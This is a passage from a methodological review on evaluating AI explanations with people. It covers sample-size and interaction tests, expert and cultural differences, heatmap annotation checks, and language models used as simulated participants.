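Rounding up so that each cell has the same number of people gives totals of 92 and 364. Both totals would nearly double if scores varied as much as they did among Baer and colleagues' participants with fully correct heatmaps.

The "16 times" in the post's title applies when the interaction is half the size of the overall effect, which the post considers a reasonable default. Detecting a 5-point difference between groups would take about 1,450 people. The imaginary experiment with novices and experts needs only about 160 people to detect either the interaction or the overall effect, because its interaction is twice as large as the overall effect. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* gives the same rule for medicine, but warns that trials are rarely large enough for interaction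 tests, so a non-significant result can wrongly suggest that a treatment works equally well for everyone. With 92 people, a real 10-point interaction would reach significance only about 29% of the time.

Researchers often can't answer questions about groups from existing data either. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps reported a technical background, as did 13 of the 48 shown heatmaps that were 55% correct. If scores varied equally among people with and without that background, the experiment could reliably detect an interaction between background and heatmap correctness only if it were at least 23 points. The overall difference between the two heatmap conditions was 16.5 points.

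Recruiting more novices cannot make up for a shortage of experts. With 12 experts, six in each condition, and a standard deviation of 0.17, the smallest detectable interaction would be about 27 points even with thousands of novices.

### Why two separate significance tests don't show a difference

A significant gain in only one group does not show that the groups differ, though researchers sometimes conclude this after testing the explanation in each group separately. Suppose 92 people take part, half of them novices and half experts, and the explanation raises novices' accuracy by 11 points and experts' by 6. If the standard deviation is 17 points in both groups, the gain is significant for novices (p = 0.03) but not for experts (p = 0.23). The difference between the gains is 5 points with a standard error of 7, so it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

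Two experiments can have very different p-values even when the difference between their results is consistent with noise. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (2016) compares experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, whose results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the two standard errors are equal, the results differ by 1.5 standard errors, and the difference itself has a standard error of 1.4 on the same scale, so it is consistent with noise. In the symptom-checker survey, the disease made a significant difference to trust for one type of explanation (p = 0.049) but narrowly missed significance for another (p = 0.053). These p-values are no evidence that the two types of explanation work differently.

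Choosing the groups after seeing the data makes a false result more likely. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suspects that many published interactions came from researchers whose main result wasn't significant, and who then split participants by other traits until they found one that was. Under CONSORT, the reporting standard for medical trials, researchers should plan subgroup analyses in advance and run a formal interaction test. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* cites four reviews, covering different periods, in which 6% to 43% of trials reported such a test.

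### Concept explanations for clinicians and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran one study with specialists and another with lay people. Their models first predict which human-defined concepts appear in an image, such as "plaque" or "scale" on skin, and then use those concepts to reach an answer. A person can inspect the concepts and change them with sliders, which updates the model's answer.

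In the specialist study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees, each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten. All the doctors saw the concepts and sliders, and half also saw heatmaps. Doctors with heatmaps got 49 of 60 diagnoses right (81.7%), and those without got 45 of 60 right (75.0%; one-tailed p = 0.09). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -4 to +17 percentage points. No doctor worked without concept explanations, so the study cannot show whether those explanations helped.

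The lay study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with suggestions from a model. Furby and colleagues divided them into eight groups by combining two models with four levels of support: no explanation, concepts alone, concepts with sliders, and concepts with sliders and heatmaps. The concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Accuracy was the share of moves that matched the best strategy:

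| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts alone | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Players with concepts did better than players without explanations (one-tailed p = 0.042). The difference would not have been significant in a two-tailed test, and this comparison was one of several. Players who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

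Furby and colleagues also report that using the sliders increased card players' agreement with the model, from 77.1% of moves to 86.7%. They suggest that clinicians treated the model as a second opinion, while card players may have followed it when unsure. But the 86.7% includes matches with any answer the model gave before or after a slider moved, so players who used the sliders had more answers to match. Agreement with the model's original answer was 76.7% when players used the sliders and 77.1% when they didn't. Clinicians agreed with the original answer 65.6% of the time when they used the sliders and 81.8% when they didn't, perhaps because they used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the model.

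Even a clear difference between the studies' results could not be attributed to expertise, because their tasks, models and comparison groups also differed. The p-values of 0.09 and 0.042 come from different comparisons, one testing the effect of adding heatmaps to concepts and the other the effect of adding concepts to a bare suggestion. A proper comparison would show clinicians and lay people the same photographs under the same conditions.

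#### What a few experts can show

Studies with specialists often have small samples because specialists are hard to recruit. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) recruited ten people and excluded five during quality control. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and master's students in public health and physiotherapy.

A handful of specialists can reveal a problem, such as a chart that two out of five misread. They may also notice that an explanation leaves out information they need, when lay participants could not know it was needed. But five or twelve specialists are too few to establish how common a problem is among their colleagues or whether an explanation improves accuracy by a few points.

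### Adapting explanations to users' expertise

If groups need different explanations, a language model could write a version for each. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with plans that assign jobs to robots and human workers on a construction site and a farm. They generated 72 explanations for three profiles: AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. The explanations also varied in detail, tone and format.

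Five computer scientists then guessed the intended profile of each explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time for the construction site and 62.4% for the farm, while random guessing among the three profiles would give 33.3%. They recognised explanations for non-experts least often, at 36.7% and 23.3%. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms in the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made explanations seem intended for AI experts. The system therefore seems to have adapted its explanations least successfully for non-experts, who are the most likely to need simpler ones.

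Recognising the intended reader is also different from understanding the explanation, and none of the five judges worked in finance. A separate survey came closer to the intended users, with 15 AI experts, 4 domain experts and 13 non-experts. They rated an initial explanation's detail, tone and format, chose the style they preferred, and then rated a new version. For the construction site, the changes in their ratings were:

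| | Higher | Unchanged | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| Non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Domain experts | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Everyone | 40 | 26 | 30 |

The adapted version did better in the pooled figures, but the domain experts' ratings mostly fell. There were four domain experts, each giving three ratings, so one or two people could have produced that reversal. Most participants said that the adapted version helped, but the survey did not test their understanding.

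*Explaining AI Without Code* compared ten machine learning novices with ten experts, all using a tool that lets people train and explain models without programming. Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each of the five explanation tasks, but the paper doesn't report separate rates for each group. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly (p = 0.082), while experts were more critical of their detail and completeness.

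The paper concludes that novices benefit from simple explanations and experts need more depth. Ratings from 20 people support this only weakly, especially since the analysis reduced each person's average score to "high" or "low". The result could also mean that novices understood less and didn't notice what was missing. Separate task scores for each group would have helped tell these possibilities apart.

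### Experts who already know the answer

In a prediction test, experts can match an accurate AI's outputs by solving the task themselves. By the earlier formula for a participant who ignores the AI, someone who is right 75% of the time would be expected to match 70% of the outputs of an AI that is right 90% of the time.

This could explain the whole pattern in the imaginary experiment. Experts with 75% accuracy on the task would score 70% with or without the explanation. Novices with 56% accuracy would start at 55%. If they learned enough about the task from the explanation to reach 75% accuracy, they would also rise to 70%. The interaction would be real, but it would show that novices had learned about the subject rather than the AI.

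Scores on the AI's mistakes would show this. If accuracy were the same on inputs the AI gets wrong as on the rest, novices' predictions would match the AI's wrong answers 44% of the time before the explanation and 25% afterwards. People who were learning how the AI behaves should get better at predicting its mistakes. Researchers who compare groups should therefore report predictions separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, and measure how well each group does the task without the AI.

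An unfamiliar task, such as Baer and colleagues' invented lines, gives everyone the same starting point, but it prevents specialists from using the knowledge that distinguishes them from other users. That knowledge can protect people from bad explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a study by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds.

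### Making measures comparable across groups

A gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy may not mean the same for people who start at 60% as for people who start at 90%. Suppose an explanation multiplies everyone's odds of a correct answer by 1.56. Novices would rise from 60% to 70% and experts from 90% to 93.3%, so novices would gain three times as many percentage points even though both groups' odds improved by the same factor.

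According to *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, such interactions may only reflect how scores relate to the underlying ability. Its rule of thumb is that an interaction is safer to interpret when the groups' lines on a graph touch or cross. In the imaginary experiment, they just touch, because novices catch up with experts at 70%. Even then, researchers would have to check that experts could have scored higher. If 70% was the best possible score, the test could not have detected any benefit to them.

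Ratings raise a different problem because people interpret words by their own standards. In Vázquez and colleagues' construction survey, the AI experts and domain experts initially received a detailed explanation, and 12 of the 19 called it a summary. If experts rate an explanation as less complete than novices do, they may just expect more detail. Disposition also affects ratings. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* cites a study in which people who were easier to satisfy were more satisfied with explanations.

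Some questions may not measure explanations at all. Furby and colleagues asked their blackjack players to rate statements about the quality of the explanations, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. Players who used the more accurate model without any explanation gave an average score of 0.74, as high as some groups who had seen concepts. These players may have been rating the model's suggestions instead.

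Researchers can reduce these problems by first asking a few people from each group what they think each question means. Factual questions should avoid terms that only one group knows, unless the aim is to test that knowledge. Researchers can also include a few questions that every group should find equally easy. If novices fail those, they may have misunderstood the instructions rather than the explanation.

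### Culture and language

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. Almost half did not report their participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 sampled only Western populations, and 75 drew conclusions about users or people in general. Only 13 of the 206 mentioned that cultural differences might limit their results.

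Psychological research cited by Peters and Carman gives some reason to expect such differences. In it, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often mentioned social roles or circumstances. For example, an American might say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, while someone from one of those countries might say that she helps because it is her job.

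AI explanations can differ in a similar way. One tutoring system told students that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest an alternative that refers to other people, such as saying that the exercise suited most users at that level. None of the 206 studies compared people's responses to these two kinds of explanation, so it is still unknown whether culture changes how well people understand them. The psychological research concerns explanations of human behaviour, and people may not apply the same habits to a credit score.

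Country is also a rough measure of culture. Peters and Carman recommend asking participants about their nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and relevant values, then finding out which best predicts their responses. This avoids treating everyone in a country as alike, but testing five traits makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance, so any trait that stands out would need to be confirmed in a new sample. WUN (2026), a network of universities, has announced an experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America on whether explanations help people trust a customised version of ChatGPT to the right degree.

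Language needs its own comparison because many people use AI systems that give explanations in English. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) uses three conditions to study how an explanation's language relates to its faithfulness: input and explanation both in English, both in another language, or an input in another language with an English explanation. Researchers could use the same conditions to test understanding. Comparing the two conditions with non-English inputs, among people who share a first language, would show how much an English explanation reduces their understanding. A comparison between English speakers and everyone else would mix this effect with differences in culture, education and familiarity with AI.

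## When experiments with people, annotation checks and simulated participants can replace one another

Testing an explanation on several user groups can take months, but once researchers have annotations, they can compute an overlap score in seconds. Simulating participants with a language model is nearly as fast. But these approaches measure different things, so one can replace another only under certain conditions.

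### Replacing an annotation check with an experiment

Researchers often compare heatmaps with human-drawn boxes to find out whether people will understand the heatmaps. If nobody has drawn boxes, researchers can test people's understanding directly. This reasoning holds under five conditions.

#### The annotations stood in for understandability

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have not agreed on what heatmaps are for or which of a user's questions they should answer. An annotation check may therefore have been meant to test something other than understanding. If a hospital wants a heatmap to show radiologists where a tumour is, comparing the heatmap with a specialist's outline tests this directly. An experiment on whether radiologists can predict the system's output cannot replace that comparison, because they might predict it perfectly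 from heatmaps that are a centimetre off target.

#### The participants come from the intended group

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 320 lay people judged whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. With heatmaps, they were more accurate than a simple automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold when judging everyday photographs from ImageNet, but less accurate than the rule when judging dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most participants didn't know enough about dogs.

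A company making a tool for dog breeders could not conclude from this that its heatmaps were useless, because breeders might notice that a heatmap highlights an ear of the wrong shape for the breed. The company would have to test breeders to find out whether the heatmaps were useful.

#### Researchers can score success against something known

A prediction test needs the AI's outputs, while a decision test needs task labels, which are sometimes doubtful even in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues examined medium-difficulty photographs that people had misjudged when given similar training photographs as the explanation. About 63% had debatable labels, often because a scene with several objects could reasonably have more than one label, so some of these "mistakes" may have been good judgements. Hate speech labels are even more open to dispute.

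#### The explanation does not leak the answer

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people use bar charts of feature attributions. Participants predicted an AI's output from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Bars of one colour counted towards one label and bars of another colour towards the other. Participants soon learned to add up the bars, or just to count which colour appeared more often. Either method usually gives the AI's answer, even if the person hasn't learned how alcohol affects it.

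When the bars were hidden during the test, the adding strategy fitted only 32–65% of sessions, depending on the dataset. In the rest, people seemed to rely on a few attributes instead. People who had trained with explanations still generally did better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something besides how to add up bars.

#### The study is large enough

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps judged 68.0% of labels correctly, and the six who used similar photographs judged 76.7% correctly. They call the photographs "significantly more useful" to experts, but the averages and standard deviations they report give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −2 to +19 points (p ≈ 0.09). The result is promising, but the photographs may have been no more useful than the heatmaps. If only five or six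 suitable specialists are available, the outlines they draw on several hundred images may be more informative than a comparison of their average scores.

### What an experiment never establishes

Even an experiment that meets all five conditions can't show that an explanation is faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmap methods produce results that don't depend on the model or its training data. They compared these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any model.

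Suppose such a heatmap traces the outline of a bird. Viewers will easily understand it to mean that the classifier responds to the bird's shape. They may rate the heatmap highly and answer every question about its content correctly. But if researchers scramble the numbers the classifier has learned and the heatmap stays the same, it can't be showing what the classifier learned. Researchers can run this check in minutes, and a comprehension test would miss the problem even with a thousand participants.

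Good predictions are better evidence, but an unfaithful explanation can also help people predict. The rule about winter photographs, for example, would help them predict the wolf classifier's answers. Hong and Roth state that a language model's explanations may improve predictions without faithfully describing how the model reached its answers.

When researchers know roughly what a model relies on, they can check whether what people understand from an explanation is faithful to the model. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at heatmaps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to a model. Separate tests of the model had given an approximate answer. Participants chose the right concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods conveyed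 the right concept, the other conveyed the wrong one. People therefore read a consistent but often false message from the heatmaps.

### Whether overlap scores predict how people will do

If explanations that match human annotations also helped people more, researchers could use overlap scores to avoid many experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with ResNet-34, a classifier that labels 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. They also had a short definition of the label and three sample photographs. Each person worked with one of five kinds of support:

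- the confidence score alone
- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- an Extremal Perturbation (EP) heatmap, which shows the small set of pixels that most raises the classifier's score for the label
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the main object in any photograph, without using the classifier
- the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar by the classifier's measure

The main-object heatmap was a demanding control because it could help people by drawing their attention to the object, even though it contained no information about ResNet-34.

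After five practice questions with feedback, participants answered 40 more, including ten easy ones that served as attention checks. After exclusions, 161 people remained in the ImageNet experiment and 159 in the dog experiment. The classifier had labelled a third of the test photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial, which means that Nguyen and colleagues had altered them almost invisibly to make the classifier fail. These were the average shares of correct judgements:

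| Support | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score alone | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, showing people similar photographs worked significantly better than showing them Grad-CAM or the main-object heatmap, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On photographs of dogs, EP heatmaps and similar photographs made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone.

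The mix of photographs strongly affects these figures. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs. Explanations generally made people accept more labels, which tends to lower accuracy when most labels are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on the original datasets, without adversarial images and with right and wrong labels in their usual proportions. By this measure, showing similar photographs was the best kind of support for dogs instead of among the worst, with 82.9% accuracy compared with 81.1% for the automatic rule.

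For everyday photographs, the same calculation gives 80.8% for the automatic rule, 84.8% for people with only the confidence score, and up to 88.8% for people with heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues credit the heatmaps with half of the eight-point improvement over the rule. But all three kinds of heatmap, including the one that did not use the classifier, beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points. Much of the heatmaps' benefit may therefore have come from showing people where the object was rather than from explaining the classifier.

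#### The correlations

For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues took 150 ordinary photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They compared the Grad-CAM and EP heatmaps with human-drawn boxes, using the pointing game, IoU, and a yes-or-no version of IoU with a threshold of 0.5. They then checked whether people did better on photographs where the heatmaps scored higher.

Correlations with people's accuracy were highest for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, at 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the version with a threshold. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. People often judged a label correctly when the heatmap barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

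The true correlations may be somewhat higher than measured. On average, only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of heatmap, so the accuracy figure for a single photograph is very noisy. If photographs' true accuracy rates averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.22 with two judgements per photograph. Even a correlation of 0.35 would be too weak for choosing explanations.

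The analysis also covers only right labels, so people could be correct only by accepting them. It shows whether well-placed heatmaps encourage people to accept right labels, but not whether they help people catch wrong ones. Overlap scores are unlikely to show this either, since Kim and colleagues found that heatmaps for a wrong class hit the object almost as often as heatmaps for the right one.

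#### Comparing methods rather than photographs

Designers usually have to choose a method rather than a photograph, and a method with a higher overlap score might still help people more on average. Testing this properly requires many methods. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) evaluated three methods (LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation) using people's ratings, objective measures of people's performance, and mathematical metrics. Each of the 166 participants saw only one method. The researchers describe the choice among these kinds of evaluation as an open question. Three methods are too few to settle it, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree completely one time in six.

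Overlap scores also can't compare heatmaps with explanations that don't mark a region. Similar photographs worked best as explanations in Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, but they don't mark a region that could be compared with an annotated box. This limitation matters because *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on heatmaps, found that other kinds of explanation usually worked better. Computed faithfulness can't replace experiments with people either, since it did not predict which heatmaps were useful in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

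### Programs that stand in for participants

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results with software. Some programs predict ratings, others imitate people's reasoning, and general-purpose language models can act as simulated participants.

#### A score trained on ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues introduced PASTA, a program that estimates how people would rate an explanation of an image classifier. They trained 24 people to rate explanations from 20 methods on six questions. Five people answered each question about each explanation, giving about 633,000 ratings. PASTA uses an existing vision-language model to convert the photograph and its heatmap into a list of numbers. A small network then estimates the rating from those numbers and the class label.

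On images and methods that were not in the training data, the best versions of PASTA had these rank correlations with the most common human rating:

| Question | PASTA | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation consistent with how I would explain the class? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Is the explanation easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |

PASTA is therefore better at estimating plausibility than ease of understanding, and even a perfect version would predict only ratings. It also can't detect an unfaithful heatmap. If two classifiers gave the same label and had identical heatmaps, PASTA would score the heatmaps the same, even if only one classifier used the highlighted area.

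Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, a method that builds heatmaps by covering random parts of a photograph, so that it also favoured heatmaps with high PASTA scores. In one example, choosing heatmaps by PASTA alone raised the estimated rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. Combining PASTA with RISE's own criterion lowered faithfulness only to 0.087. In another example, faithfulness hardly changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn against optimising for human preferences alone. PASTA could still help designers discard cluttered heatmaps before an experiment.

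#### A model of how people reason

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoAX, a program that imitates how people use feature attributions to predict an AI's output. To build it, they asked 20 students to think aloud while making predictions and identified several strategies, such as adding up the attribution bars or recalling past cases that resembled the new one on its most important attributes.

CoAX stores the examples it has seen and gives more weight to recent ones and to those that resemble the new case:

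weight of an example = e^(−*α* × difference from the new case) / √(time since it was seen)

The value *α* controls how quickly the weight falls as examples become less similar. CoAX leaves out examples that are too old. The probability that it chooses a label is that label's share of the total weight. For example, if the examples in memory are two "high quality" wines with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 and one "low quality" wine with a weight of 0.2, the probability of choosing "high quality" is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Each strategy uses a different set of attributes or scores in this calculation, except that people who can see coloured bars add up the bars instead.

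Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 online participants on data about wine, forests and incomes. Simulated groups had almost the same pattern of average scores as the human groups, with a correlation of 0.99. This shows that CoAX can describe the results, but it doesn't show that CoAX could have predicted them, because the researchers had chosen the simulations' values and the share of simulated participants using each strategy to fit these same people.

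CoAX's advantage over other programs is also less clear than the paper suggests. CoAX assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than three standard machine-learning models did. But when participants had trained with coloured bars, two of the three did better than CoAX on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable values.

CoAX is more useful for suggesting experiments. In simulations with wine data, showing more attributes made predictions less accurate without explanations but more accurate with coloured bars. The bars can give away the answer, so the improvement may only mean that more bars make the answer easier to add up. The simulations also kept the same mix of strategies, whereas real people might stop adding up the bars when there are nine of them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that firm conclusions still require experiments with real users.

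#### Language models as judges

Hong and Roth also gave their prediction task to two language-model judges, a weaker and a stronger one:

| Who predicted | Average gain from explanations |
|---|---|
| Weaker language model | about 31 points |
| Stronger language model | about 15 points |
| People | 2 points |

A researcher who tested only the language models would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful. But the models' predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on yes-or-no answers.

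The gains are not strictly comparable. The human experiment used 50 questions and explanations from GPT-4 only, while the judges' averages cover explanations from three models. The judges could also abstain. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right on only 40.5% of the follow-ups with added background facts, which suggests that unanswered questions counted as failures. Part of its gain may therefore come from answering more often when given explanations. Even so, people gained 2 points and the judges 15 or 31, a difference large enough to make the judges a poor guide to how much an explanation helps people.

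#### Repeating an experiment with simulated users

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to reproduce Rel-A.I., an experiment with 50 people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including college mathematics and law. Many explanation experiments also study this decision, although Rel-A.I. did not involve explanations.

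Wang and Hu had open language models make the same choice. These are the rates of reliance for college mathematics:

| | Certain wording | Unsure wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.6% | 75.5 points |
| Mistral Small | 43.2% | 13.5% | 29.7 points |
| Qwen 72B | 55.2% | 0.9% | 54.3 points |

The language models reproduced the obvious pattern that people rely more on confident answers, but not its size. Mistral Small came closest to the human rates overall, with an average error of 22.5 points. For differences between subjects, its average error was 8.3 points, compared with an expected error of about 3.5 points from repeating the experiment with new people and 4.6 points from assuming that the subject made no difference.

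Giving the simulated participants varied personalities did not solve the problem. For one small model, Phi 3.5 mini, it reduced the average error in reliance from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error in differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. So a change that makes simulated people look more realistic on average can make a comparison less accurate.

This is one attempt to match a single human experiment, using older open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The best current models might do better, but researchers would still have to compare them with people on a similar task to find out.

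### Assuming simulated answers are human or correcting them

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using simulated answers. Some researchers check that a language model gives human-like answers in one setting, then treat its answers as interchangeable with people's in a related setting. Others collect answers from some people in the new experiment and use them to estimate and correct the simulation's errors.

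Treating a model's answers as interchangeable with people's requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the model did not see the test questions or similar ones in training, because its success on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. The second is that its errors do not distort the comparison researchers want to make. If a simulation overestimated everyone's accuracy by 10 points, the difference between two groups would still be correct. Hong and Roth's judges do not meet the second assumption, because seeing explanations increased their accuracy far more than it increased people's.

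High accuracy on individual answers doesn't guarantee a correct comparison either. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting estimate was off by about 30% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They also cite a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Such false positives are a serious risk in research on explanations, where many real effects are small.

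#### How the correction works

Suppose researchers test an explanation on 100 people in each condition. They also have a language model simulate those same people, followed by 5,000 others in each condition. One common way to combine the results is:

corrected average = human average + *w* × (average of the extra simulations − average of the simulations of the real people)

The weight *w* determines how much the simulations affect the result. With a weight of 1, some invented prediction scores would work out like this:

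| | With explanation | Without explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66% | 62% | 4 points |
| Simulations of those people | 84% | 61% | 23 points |
| Extra simulations | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Corrected | 67% | 61% | 6 points |

The simulations alone suggest a gain of 25 points. But they overestimate real people's scores by 18 points with the explanation and underestimate them by 1 point without it. Correcting for both errors reduces the gain to 6 points. In practice, the method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If the simulations barely help predict people's answers, the weight falls towards zero and the human result stays almost unchanged.

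The correction assumes that the real and simulated participants represent the same population. If all the real participants are students, their answers can't show how the simulation goes wrong for pensioners. Hullman and colleagues report that language models tend to be less accurate for some groups, including older people, and that their answers vary less than people's do. A simulation could therefore miss a split between high and low scorers like the one in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

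So far, simulated participants have only modestly reduced the number of people needed. In one study by Broska and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. With the same gain, an experiment that needs 125 people per group would still need about 111. Hullman and colleagues point out that once researchers have enough human data to estimate the simulation's errors reliably, they may have enough to answer their question without the simulation.

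Simulations carry less risk when researchers use them only to plan a study. Researchers can use them to find confusing instructions or to decide which of many designs to test first, then draw their conclusions from experiments with people. This can still waste effort, because the simulation may lead them to choose a design that doesn't help people or discard one that does.

### Matching the test to the question

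An annotation check remains the better choice when the main concern is where the evidence is and specialists agree on the location. If a tumour's position is known, comparing a heatmap with the tumour's outline directly measures how far off the heatmap is. The comparison does not show whether the heatmap improves diagnosis. *How explainable AI affects human performance* describes a study by Jungmann and colleagues in which heatmaps alone did not make diagnoses more accurate, but heatmaps together with the AI's predictions and scores did.

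Annotations also suit software that changes often. Wang and Hu note that, in their task, each revision of a model or its interface would require new participants. A developer who releases a new version weekly can instead compare each version's heatmaps with the same annotated images. If the average overlap falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the developer can look for the cause in the model and the explanation method, and run an experiment if the change might affect users. A stable score is less informative because people's performance can change while the overlap stays the same.

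The table shows which test suits each question and what researchers need to know to score it.

| Question | What researchers need | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap mark a known lesion or object? | An agreed outline | Annotation check |
| Does the explanation resemble people's own reasons? | Annotations from each user group | Separate overlap score for each group |
| Does it reflect what drove the output? | A planted or otherwise known reason | Comparison with that reason |
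| Does it depend on the model at all? | Access to the model | Scrambling the model and checking whether the explanation changes |
| Can users predict the AI? | The AI's outputs on new inputs | Prediction test that prevents leakage |
| Do users make better decisions? | Task labels | Decision test against a group that sees only the AI's answer |
| Do users know what the explanation leaves out? | Facts about that type of explanation | Comprehension test with some unanswerable questions |
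| Do users find it clear or tiring? | No correct answers | Ratings from intended users |
| Has a software update changed the explanations? | A fixed set of annotated inputs | Repeated annotation check, with an experiment after a large change |
| Which of many designs should people test first? | Human results from a similar task | Simulated participants, followed by an experiment |
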